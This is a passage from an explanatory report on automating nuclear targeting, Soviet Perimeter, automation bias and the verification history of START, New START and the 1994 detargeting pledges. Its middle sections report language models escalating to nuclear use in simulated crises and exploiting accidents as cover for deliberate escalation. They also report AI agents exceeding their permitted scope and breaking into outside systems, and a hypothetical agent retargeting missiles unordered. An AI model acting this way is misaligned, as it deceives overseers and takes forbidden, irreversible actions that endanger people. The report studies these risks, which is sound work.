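4. The post could then order a launch. Special command missiles would deliver the order directly to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

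Machines did the sensing and transmitting. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a network of radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors and an automatic check of the link to the leadership. If the link was down, authority to launch passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

It is unclear how much that official could decide. RAND, a US research organization, describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. That description could still include a crew, since a bunker officer is not a national leader. RAND lists a false indication of attack from the system as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war. Podvig says it is unknown how autonomously the crew could act. He cites Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss a fully automatic mode, which leaders could have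 switched on in a dangerous period after warning the adversary. The idea lacked support among leaders, and according to those documents the system never operated that way.

Podvig's account is better supported on this point because it rests on Soviet documents, though he acknowledges that the record is fragmentary. Perimeter is therefore good evidence that a nuclear state will delegate a launch decision in advance to people it cannot supervise, but much weaker evidence that a state would leave the decision to a machine.

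None of these accounts describes Perimeter as choosing targets. If Felgenhauer was right that Russian missiles received their targets only with the launch signal, the command missiles would also have had to transmit a choice of plan, and the bunker crew would have relied on plans that others had prepared. Soviet designers also set a standard that an unauthorized launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig does not mention a similar standard for an unintended change of targets.

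### Why a government might give up control on purpose

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could make a nuclear threat more believable. Carrying out a threat against another nuclear power would be close to suicidal, so the opponent may assume that a leader is bluffing. A computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless someone has programmed it to. Handing it the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, because the leader can no longer back down.

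They tested this with survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. Some read that President Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of a Russian nuclear strike by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed such NATO attacks was 20 percent under the automated threat and 10.9 percent when the decision was Putin's.

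The researchers also surveyed 117 members of Parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the MPs put the chance of a strike at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated. They were still about 9 points less likely to support crossing the red line under an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for a wider audience, says that automation made the threats more credible. That holds for the public samples but not for the MPs, who are closer to the people who would decide.

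The same incentive would probably lead governments to automate retargeting less often. Survey participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the automated system was on. An opponent would find it much harder to confirm that software now controlled a missile's target data, and could more easily dismiss a threat it could not confirm. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test automated targeting but suggest it for later research.

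### When approval becomes a habit

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much and stop checking it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task and provided some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Volunteers with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it, and missed problems that the aid failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

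An officer reviewing target changes could make both kinds of error, by approving a bad change or by failing to notice that the program had left something out. Training may help. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to over-trust it. The effect leveled off among those who knew the most. But the volunteers were not missile officers working under two-person rules, so the effect may be larger or smaller among such officers.

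The usual counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported several American missiles. He judged the alarm false, which War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* attributes to the suspiciously low number of missiles and the fact that ground radars had not picked them up. Petrov could check the warning against other information. An officer reviewing a proposed target list may have only the list and the data the program used to produce it, and without independent evidence even a conscientious officer adds little protection.

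Large batches are also harder to check. Suppose an officer has time to examine 20 of 400 changes properly, and five of the 400 are wrong. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is about 23 percent. If 100 of the changes were wrong, the chance would be above 99 percent. Spot checks are much better at exposing a widespread error than a handful of bad changes. They also depend on the officer recognizing a bad change on seeing it, which is a lot to assume if the bad changes all look militarily sensible.

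However, *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. It attributes the danger to poor applications of automation, which can make a command system opaque to its users. People who prepare targets by hand also make mistakes, and nobody has published a comparison of the error rates of manual and automated targeting.

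### Language models in simulated crises

Pravda.Ru reported secondhand that AI models escalated in 95 percent of simulated nuclear crises. The claim comes from an experiment at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games.

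In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 possible actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same figure for threats instead. The paper supports both, because both sides also made nuclear signals in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one.

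The game encouraged escalation. Whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model could therefore win by using nuclear weapons, whereas a real leader would have to face the consequences. This probably explains part of the 95 percent figure, but it does less to explain why no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

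Two details matter more for retargeting than the headline figure. The first is that the model once treated a description of its situation as something close to an order. Some scenarios included a line saying that the model's opportunity might not come again. In its written reasoning for one game, Claude cited that line as an instruction and as a reason to press its advantage by threatening a strategic nuclear attack. This is a single example, but the agent in the hypothetical case of the 300 missiles made the same kind of mistake.

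GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The median score for GPT-5.2's highest action in a game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a tester who had tried only the games without deadlines would have called the model cautious. Anyone certifying a targeting agent would face the same problem, because most tests take place in peacetime and the agent would matter most in a crisis.

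### Agents that left their permitted scope

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their permitted scope during security evaluations and broken into the systems of outside organizations. In some of these cases, human errors in configuring the evaluation were partly responsible. But because the incidents involved real programs acting on real networks, they are the most direct evidence that an agent can exceed its authority without anyone telling it to.

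It would be very hard for an outside agent to reach a Minuteman missile, because the system uses separate buried cables, encryption and a second control center that compares data. An automated controller's job would require some of the access that an outsider would have to steal, so the remaining barriers would be the limits on what the controller could do with that access.

None of this evidence measures how often a missile controller would make an unordered change. Schwartz and Horowitz measured what people believed about an imaginary threat to launch. Payne observed language models in a game. He writes that no one proposes letting them make nuclear decisions, though he thinks AI may come to help select targets. The volunteers in the automation bias experiments were doing other tasks. The disclosed incidents show that agents can exceed their scope, but calculating a rate would also require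 the number of times that comparable agents stayed within it. Real targeting systems use certified programs, trained crews and fixed procedures, which could make them safer than the systems studied or only different from them.

For a direct test, researchers could build a replica of a launch control center, staff it with trained crews and feed it months of ordinary target changes with a few planted errors. They would then count how many wrong changes reached the simulated missiles. No public source reports such a test, although a military may have run one in secret.

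### Two automated planners reacting to each other

So far, each change that no person ordered has stayed within one country. If two opposed states both automated their targeting, a mistake on one side could set off changes on the other. A simple model shows when such a reaction would grow.

Suppose states A and B each have 400 missiles, none of them aimed at the other's silos. Each state has a planner, a program that detects signs that the other side is targeting its silos and responds by aiming missiles at the other side's silos. A fault in A's planner aims ten missiles at B's silos. If each planner responds with twice the number it detects, B aims 20, A raises its total to 40, B raises its total to 80, A goes to 160, and B goes to 320. With the sixth response, A has aimed its entire force at B's silos, and no person on either side has ordered any of the retargeting.

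If each planner instead responds with half the number it detects, B aims five missiles, A cuts its own number to two or three, and the reaction soon dies out. In general, the reaction fades if the product of the two response rates is below 1, and grows until no missiles are left to aim if it is above 1. If A responds with twice the number it detects but B with only a quarter, the product is one half, so the reaction still fades. One cautious state could therefore stop the loop without the other's agreement.

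The model leaves out the main obstacle to such a loop, which is that neither planner has access to the other's target data. Worst-case planning would also weaken the loop, because a planner that already assumes every opposing missile is aimed at its silos has nothing new to respond to. A real loop would have to depend on activity that sensors can detect. For example, A's planner might send drones to find and target B's mobile launchers, and B's planner might detect the search and scatter them. A's planner might then classify the scattering as preparation for an attack and assign more missiles to the launchers, although each planner had responded reasonably to the data it had.

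Payne's games between copies of the same model fit the idea that the response rule matters. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. In a different scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling. Each model played one such game, so the results only illustrate the idea.

Automated systems in financial markets have already reacted faster than people could intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a state cannot take back missiles it has launched. Crews can reverse retargeting, but only before launch.

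Biased inputs could start a loop even if nothing malfunctioned. The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its users selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed, and this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise. VRYAN only advised people. If it had been connected to a planner that could retarget missiles, its users' suspicions could have changed their targets directly.

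Engineers could break a loop by setting a planner to ignore small changes, or by capping the number of missiles it may retarget before a person has to decide. Either would hold down the response rate. A delay alone would not, because a loop that doubles once a day still reaches 400 missiles within a week. But it would give officers time to notice the pattern and use information the planners lack, including what the other government says over a hotline.

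### Could the other side tell a fault from an order?

Payne built this problem into his game. Nuclear actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more extreme by accident. The player responsible was told about the accident, but the opponent saw only the resulting action. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. In one game, GPT-5.2 drastically escalated by choosing an expanded nuclear campaign, though it described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned the campaign into all-out war. The models also tried to exploit their accidents. In one case, Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation might provide cover for a deliberate one.

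A state that detected a force-wide change of targets would be in a similar position to Payne's players. Its conclusion should depend heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose that a state preparing to attack has a 90 percent chance of retargeting its whole force in a given week, and that a state with no such plans has a 2 percent chance, through routine work or a fault. If attack preparations are under way in one week out of 10,000, detecting a change raises the probability that the state is preparing an attack to less than half a percent. If a crisis has raised the initial odds to one in 100, the same change raises the probability to 31 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fault that is harmless in normal times could be extremely dangerous in a crisis.

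A claim that the change was a fault would be weak evidence, because an attacker would have good reason to say the same. It would be more useful to know whether bombers, submarines and mobile launchers were also preparing. The targets might also help if a spy could obtain them, because a corrupted database might leave missiles aimed at empty fields, which no planner would choose deliberately.

A more capable program makes this problem worse. In the hypothetical case, the agent that aimed 300 missiles at silos produced a coherent plan for a first strike. An opponent who obtained the full target list would see exactly what a commander preparing an attack would order.

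There is some evidence that leaders can allow for accidents. Podvig, drawing on an interview with Khromov, writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have assumed it was an accident. That restraint depended on the event being small, whereas a change across hundreds of missiles looks organized whatever its cause.

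### Who answers for a breach that no leader chose

If a state made a legally binding promise not to aim missiles at another state and its software did so anyway, it would have trouble escaping responsibility. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and it is the armed forces who choose to run the software. Most promises about human control of nuclear weapons are political, however, so breaking one would damage trust without giving the other side a legal claim.

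Responsibility within the state is harder to settle. The president who signed a standing order is answerable for what it permits, at least if advisers explained the risk. It would be less fair to blame the officer who approved 60 changes in four minutes if commanders had set a pace that made proper checking impossible. When an agent follows a badly worded instruction, the commander who wrote it, the engineers who built the agent and the officials who certified it could each blame the others. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says that there are still no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms for keeping a human in the loop.

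Detailed records could show a government's own investigators who approved a change, how long the review took and which permissions the software had used. The other government would want to see the same records before it believed that no leader had ordered the change. But sharing them would reveal where the missiles had been aimed before the fault and how the command system works, which are among the secrets a nuclear state guards most closely.

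## What treaty inspectors could count, and why target data stayed out of reach

For more than twenty years, Russian and American officers visited each other's missile bases, chose a missile and counted its warheads, but they had no way to find out where it would go if launched. The inspections took place under START I, a 1991 treaty that expired in December 2009, and New START, which took effect in February 2011.

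### Limits on numbers

New START set three limits for each country. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains them:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, whether deployed or not

The limit of 800 was meant to stop either country from keeping a large stock of empty launchers that it could quickly fill.

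Under New START, each reentry vehicle on a missile counted as one warhead, even if it carried a conventional weapon. START I had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, even when a missile carried fewer. New START kept a fixed number for bombers, counting each as one warhead. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so an actual count would have been zero. According to the American analysis, bombers are also too slow for a first strike and therefore stabilizing. So negotiators did consider how each side might use its weapons, but they wrote their conclusions into rules about types of hardware.

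None of the three limits depended on targets or settings. In the earlier example of 400 missiles and 300 silos, the count under New START would have been 400 deployed missiles and 400 warheads for every target list, whether an attack would leave all 300 silos standing or only 44, at a kill probability of 0.8. The improved fuze on American submarine warheads did not change the count either.

Counting missiles still protects an opponent by limiting the worst case. If a treaty cut the 400 missiles to 200, even the most threatening target list would leave 140 silos standing instead of 44. But the opponent could not tell from the count how close the current target list was to that worst case.

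### How each country checked the other

Satellites and other national technical means supplied most of the information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Under New START, each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its forces from them, but could still use its normal covers and shelters at missile bases.

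The two governments also exchanged a database of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with locations, and updated it every six months. Between updates they sent notifications. If a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, its government had to notify the other within five days. Each government also had to give notice 48 hours before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, which helped the other track the missile by satellite. The countries exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in the treaty's first 11 months, or about five a day.

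Each missile had a unique identifier, a permanent number marked on its first stage and copied on or near its launcher. If, for example, Russia reported that it had moved missile 217 from a silo to a repair depot, American analysts could look for the move in satellite images, and inspectors who later visited the depot could read the number. A secret spare missile would have had no entry in the database.

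Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with operational weapons. The other eight were Type Two, which mostly covered sites such as storage depots and test ranges, or weapons and silos that a country said it had eliminated. Inspectors could count warheads on deployed missiles only during Type One inspections. Malmstrom Air Force Base's *Russians visit, confirm Malmstrom ICBM launchers eliminated under treaty* describes a Type Two visit in which Russian inspectors checked that earth and gravel filled an old launcher tube.

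New START had fewer kinds of inspection than START I, which had twelve types of inspections and exhibitions, but its warhead inspections were more exact. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* criticizes the treaty for keeping only two parts of the old verification system relatively intact. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that inspectors could now check the actual number of warheads on a missile, while under START I they could confirm only that the number did not exceed the maximum for its type.

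Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major verification failures under START I, New START or the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That is a strong record, although undiscovered cheating would not appear in it.

### One inspection, from the airport to the silo

The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* gives the procedure in great detail. A Russian warhead inspection at an American missile base would have gone like this:

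1. Russia gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten inspectors would arrive in the United States. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base.
2. Within another hour, the base had to keep its closed silo doors shut, keep its missiles on site and start no work on fitting or removing warheads. The United States had 24 hours to bring the team there.
3. An escort told the team in writing how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The team leader then chose one missile.
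4. At the silo, inspectors used a satellite receiver to check that its coordinates matched those in the database.
5. The inspectors watched from within 50 meters as the silo door opened. The crew could then prepare the front section, which holds the warheads, out of sight. If the crew did this in a separate room, inspectors first checked that it contained no other warheads, and then watched or sealed the exits.
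6. The crew could put a separate cover over each reentry vehicle and over other equipment.
7. Each inspector could look at the front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five meters away, and count the covered shapes.

The inspectors learned how many reentry vehicles the missile carried and very little else. The covers hid the design of the reentry vehicles and the fuzes inside them.

Sometimes the front section also held an object that the escort said was not nuclear, such as a decoy. The host could prove this with a neutron detector, because nuclear warheads emit neutrons. The team first measured the average natural background count, b. An object removed from the missile passed as non-nuclear if its count was no higher than b + 4√b. With a background count of 400, the limit was 400 + 4 × 20, or 480. Inspectors could use the detector only on these objects, not to study the warheads.

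The rules also limited what inspectors could bring. The host examined their equipment to make sure it had no use beyond inspection, and only the host could take photographs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) notes that negotiators even agreed on flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". Nothing in the procedure let inspectors connect a device to the guidance computer. At a missile base, they could inspect missiles, their first stages and mobile launchers, but not the consoles that send the target data.

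### Why checking a few missiles was enough

On each Type One visit to a missile base, inspectors could count the warheads on one missile. A country could inspect at most two facilities twice in the same year, and any other facility only once. Because the United States has three ICBM bases, Russian inspectors could count the warheads on at most five of the 400 Minuteman missiles each year.

Five checks a year is a small sample, but it would probably have exposed large-scale cheating. Suppose the United States had secretly put extra warheads on 100 of the 400 missiles. Inspectors choosing at random would have had about a 76 percent chance of finding at least one of these missiles in a year, and about a 99 percent chance over three years, with 15 checks. If only 20 missiles had carried extra warheads, the chance would have been 23 percent after one year and 54 percent after three.

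The chance of finding extra warheads grows with repeated inspections because they are slow to add and remove, so they would probably still be there when the next team arrived. Targets can change between visits, so each of fifteen checks of target data would show only the targets set at that moment, which the host could have arranged shortly beforehand.

### Why negotiators left targets out

Governments design verification to fit a treaty's limits, the Congressional Research Service explains, and they may not need other information even if it would interest their intelligence agencies. New START did not limit targets, so inspectors had no reason to look at them. The treaty documents give no clear reason why negotiators never limited targets, but several features of target data would have made such a limit very hard to accept or enforce.

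No one can see a missile's target data from outside. An inspector standing five meters from the warheads would see the same covered shapes whether the missile held the coordinates of a Russian silo or of a patch of ocean.

Target data is also among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets. A full list of American targets would show Russia which of its sites American intelligence had found, which it had missed and which it considered most important. It would also reveal American plans against other countries.

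The two governments did exchange the exact coordinates of their silos, which they agreed not to publish. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, told the Council on Foreign Relations that both countries had grown used to having their deployments "laid bare to the other side". But satellites could already find the silos, so sharing their coordinates revealed much less than sharing a target list would have.

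Finally, either side could reverse a change of targets almost at once. Even if both governments had been willing to show their target data, one side could have loaded harmless targets before an inspection and restored the old ones afterwards.

Under Article VIII of New START, a country that decided its own actions might look ambiguous had to take steps to prevent misunderstanding, which could include giving advance notice of increased readiness. A government could have used this provision to announce a routine, force-wide change of targets. But the duty depended on the government's own judgment, and a government had little reason to think that a change nobody else could see might look ambiguous. If a fault or an automated controller had changed the targets, the government might not have known there was anything to announce.

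### Twenty days against ten hours

Eighteen inspections a year is an average of one every 20 days. Crews can load new targets into the whole Minuteman force in under ten hours, so they could in principle retarget it 48 times between inspections. The table compares other treaty procedures with that ten-hour figure.

| Treaty procedure | Time | Complete changes of target possible |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an inspection until arrival at the base | About 60 hours | 6 |
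| Notification that a missile has left its silo | Up to 5 days | 12 |
| Reply to a request for a meeting on compliance | Up to 15 days | 36 |
| Average gap between inspections of any type | 20 days | 48 |
| Average gap between Type One inspections | 36 days | About 87 |
| Update of the full database | 6 months | About 440 |

The comparison shows that the treaty's timing was far too slow for a limit on targets, even though no military would retarget its force 48 times in 20 days.

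More frequent visits would not have solved the problem. Once the team leader had named a base, the host had up to 24 hours to bring the inspectors there. That was long enough to replace the targets of every missile at the base, and crews could switch to any targets already stored in the missiles in seconds. The freeze on activity before an inspection covered silo doors, missiles and warheads, which satellites had some chance of observing, but a freeze on target data would have needed its own method of verification.

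### How much verification is enough

No verification system can detect every violation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has traditionally considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it is confident that it can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Small violations may go unnoticed under this standard.

Verification can detect a breach of limits on missile warheads in time for the other country to respond. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that loading more warheads onto American submarines would take many months, because each submarine would have to return to port. Inspections a few weeks apart, together with constant satellite coverage, would give Russia time to notice and respond.

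The United States apparently applied the standard in this way to Russia. A US compliance report found that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. State Department reports nevertheless found no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. The United States made this assessment using only national technical means, because inspections had already stopped.

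Warheads on bombers were harder to count, since the United States could load hundreds of stored nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Negotiators avoided tracking this loading by counting each bomber as one warhead, whether or not it was loaded. They had no comparable rule for targets, but a military planner who assumes that every opposing missile threatens a silo is similarly using a fixed assumption in place of a fact that can change quickly.

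If a treaty forbade each country to aim missiles at the other's silos, a country that broke it could retarget its whole force in ten hours. The missiles would take about another 30 minutes to arrive, and the other country would have to detect the change and finish its response before then. With inspections every 20 days, an inspector would arrive on average ten days after the change. If the missiles already held the forbidden targets in memory, the other country would have little more than the flight time to detect the change and respond.

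The available responses to a targeting violation are also dangerous. A government that discovers extra warheads can protest, negotiate or slowly add warheads of its own. If it discovers that hundreds of missiles have just been retargeted at its silos, it may retarget its own force or prepare to launch early. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* includes the difficulty of responding among the factors that determine whether verification is effective, and a ban on certain targets would rate poorly on that factor.

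It is less clear that such a violation would matter militarily. A planner who already assumes the worst needs a treaty only to limit the number of weapons. The violation would matter mainly in a crisis, to leaders trying to judge whether an attack was coming.

Allan Krass opens his 1985 book on verification by observing that arguments about verification standards often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all. Someone who opposed any promise about targets could demand perfect verification, knowing that nobody could provide it.

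### From suspended inspections to no treaty

The United States and Russia agreed to stop inspections when the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, and never resumed them. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits but stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then withheld its own data. American teams continued to practice, and *Mighty Ninety, DTRA conduct mock New START inspection* (Gunsauls, 2023) describes a July 2023 rehearsal at F.E. Warren Air Force Base, held in case Russian inspectors returned.

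In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Trump wanted a new and improved treaty instead. Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

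American and Russian officials reportedly discussed a six-month informal arrangement in Abu Dhabi around the time the treaty expired. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but Christopher Yeaw, the US official responsible for arms control, said on 17 February that he knew of "no such agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Yeaw said the United States had proposed multilateral talks. The United States wanted a future agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. China said it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. Liang notes that senior American and Chinese officials had discussed nuclear weapons in November 2023 but did not continue the talks.

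Michael Elliott, who represented the US military's top officers in the New START negotiations, expects the loss of inspections to make intelligence estimates less precise. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that commanders would then become more cautious and ask for more weapons. The promise not to interfere with satellites has also lapsed, so analysts might be quicker to suspect an attack if a warning satellite stopped working.

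Published proposals for a successor still deal mainly with what governments can count or observe. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends five priorities for new talks with Russia, including limits on short-range nuclear weapons and a restart of data exchanges, none of which concerns targets. The Federation of American Scientists considers inspections politically implausible for now and suggests that countries could instead cooperate to make satellite monitoring more effective. That could help countries count launchers, but it would not reveal the target data inside the launchers.

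Under Putin's offer, each government would have had to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance. In 1994, the two countries had already made an unverified agreement to stop aiming missiles at each other.

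## The 1994 agreement to stop aiming missiles at each other

On 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin met in Moscow and promised to detarget their strategic missiles. Detargeting means leaving a missile in peacetime with no target, or with one in the open ocean. The *Moscow Declaration* (1994), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, makes the whole commitment in one clause: "by not later than May 30, 1994, those missiles will not be targeted". After that, the two countries would no longer run their nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". The declaration provides for no inspections or data exchange and sets no end date.

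Yeltsin had already made a similar promise on his own in early 1992, when he announced that Russia would no longer aim long-range missiles at American cities. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Aim Missiles Away From Russia, Ukraine* (1994) reports that several top Russian officials later conceded that Moscow had left its old targets in place. American and Russian officers then spent about 18 months working out a joint plan. General Igor Sergeyev, who commanded Russia's land-based missiles, flew to Strategic Command's headquarters in Omaha in December 1993 to settle the plan.

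### What each side changed

The White House (1994) described the American part as a change of control settings. Until then, the missiles had normally been set to targets from the war plan. Three of the four American missile types would hold no targeting information: the submarine-based Trident I and Trident II, and the land-based MX, also called Peacekeeper.

The Air Force could not leave Minuteman III without a target in the same way because, according to the White House, its older computer needs a constant alignment reference. Presumably the guidance system has to stay lined up with some direction while the missile waits. The Air Force therefore gave Minuteman ocean targets. On 31 May the Pentagon reported that it had finished doing this for all 500 Minuteman III missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*.

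Much less is public about what Russia did. The White House reported only that Russia "has told the United States" that its measures were comparable. Vladimir Kozin, an arms control official in the Russian Foreign Ministry, wrote in *Nukes Without Targets*, published in The Moscow Times, that Russia would withdraw the flight programs from all its strategic missiles by the deadline. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, gives a similar account in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a working paper for a US commission on missile threats. He writes that the Russian military met its obligation by putting its ICBMs on a "zero flight plan".

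Felgenhauer, the Russian defense journalist, had inferred that Russian missiles were already kept without targets. If he was right, Russia had little or nothing to change. Kozin's account implies that the missiles held flight programs until 1994. Kozin was closer to the decision than Felgenhauer, but he supported the agreement and had a reason to present it as a real change.

### How quickly either side could undo it

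Everyone who gave a figure agreed that crews could restore wartime targets quickly. Waller (1997), a critic of the agreement, quotes two senior Russian officers on this in the testimony *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* gives a general estimate of the time needed in both countries.

| Who gave the estimate | Missiles | Time |
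|---|---|---|
| Blair | All Russian silo missiles | 10 seconds |
| Federation of American Scientists | Both countries' missiles | Seconds to minutes |
| Kozin | Both countries' missiles | Minutes |
| General Sergeyev, quoted by Waller | Most of the Russian missiles he commanded | Minutes, including launch |
| Experts cited by the Los Angeles Times | American missiles | Within 15 minutes |
| Rear Admiral Patrushev, quoted by Waller | Russian submarine missiles | One hour |

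The estimates differ partly because they are for different things. Sergeyev included the time to launch. Patrushev was referring to submarines away from their bases, which new orders may take longer to reach. Blair's figure is for Signal-A, a computer network that he says the General Staff could use to re-aim all the silo missiles from its command posts. He does not give a source for the figure.

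American officials told the Los Angeles Times that detargeting would reduce tension by slowing the "hair-trigger" response. Blair warned in the same article that it could have the opposite effect, because commanders might want to order a launch earlier to leave time to restore the targets. By the time he wrote his working paper, he had concluded that detargeting had neither effect, because crews load targets as a normal part of a wartime launch and the agreement therefore did not lengthen preparations "by even a single solitary second". If he was right, detargeting neither created new pressure to launch early nor gave leaders more time to think.

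### A promise that nobody could check

Neither government could confirm that the other had complied, because treaty inspections did not cover target data. Kozin thought specialists could attach tamper-proof tags to each missile's computer and read them by satellite, though he doubted this would work for submerged submarines.

The problem became a political dispute in Washington because Clinton kept citing the agreement as an achievement. In June 1997 Representative Curt Weldon of Pennsylvania told Congress that the president had said on 130 occasions that no Russian missiles were pointed at America or its children. Weldon also said that a Pentagon report the year before had found that the United States could not verify this. His amendment, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), would have required the president to certify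 three things:

- whether the United States could verify by technical means that a Russian ICBM was not aimed at it
- how long Russia would need to retarget such a missile
- whether the missile would return to an American target automatically if it launched by accident

Ron Dellums of California spoke against the amendment but accepted its purpose. He objected that no president could certify how long another country would need to retarget its missiles, and he asked for a report instead. He also wanted the bill to call for more work on verification.

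Weldon had a political motive, because he feared that Clinton's statements were weakening public support for missile defense and military spending. But the two men agreed that the United States could not verify the pledge, so Clinton could accurately say only that Russia claimed to have stopped aiming missiles at the United States.

Some of the administration's statements went further than the agreement. Waller counted at least 33 times that Clinton or Vice President Gore said no nuclear missiles were aimed at the United States. China also had missiles and, according to Waller, had rejected an American offer of a detargeting agreement.

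### Britain, China and Yeltsin's surprise in Paris

Other nuclear states made similar promises. Britain and Russia agreed on 15 February 1994 to detarget their strategic missiles by the same May deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge*, but the Federation of American Scientists calls the British step unilateral. China and Russia signed a joint statement in 1994 that covered detargeting and a promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other.

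The United States and China reached a similar agreement in June 1998. About a week later, a Pentagon spokesman said he understood that the two governments had not yet worked out any details. He added that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994. Any practical effect therefore depended on what China did.

When Russia and NATO signed a cooperation agreement in Paris on 27 May 1997, Yeltsin said that the weapons aimed at the countries present would "have their warheads removed", according to the English translation. Clinton's spokesman said the president would ask Yeltsin what he meant. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Yeltsin's Missile Pledge*, officials in Moscow soon explained that Russia would only erase the missiles' targeting programs and replace them with "zero flight missions".

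The two versions differed greatly in military terms. Satellites could observe the removal of warheads, which would take weeks to reverse, according to *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997). Crews could restore erased targets in seconds or minutes without anyone outside noticing.

The corrected promise added very little. The Jamestown Foundation points out that Russia, the United States, Britain and France had already stopped aiming at one another, so only NATO's non-nuclear members stood to benefit. Even their protection should not have been new, because the White House had said in 1994 that neither side's strategic forces would target any country.

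### Would detargeting help in an accident?

Supporters gave a practical reason for detargeting as well as a political one. They argued that a missile launched by accident would not hit a city or military base in the other country. This could matter a great deal because neither country can order a missile to destroy itself after launch.

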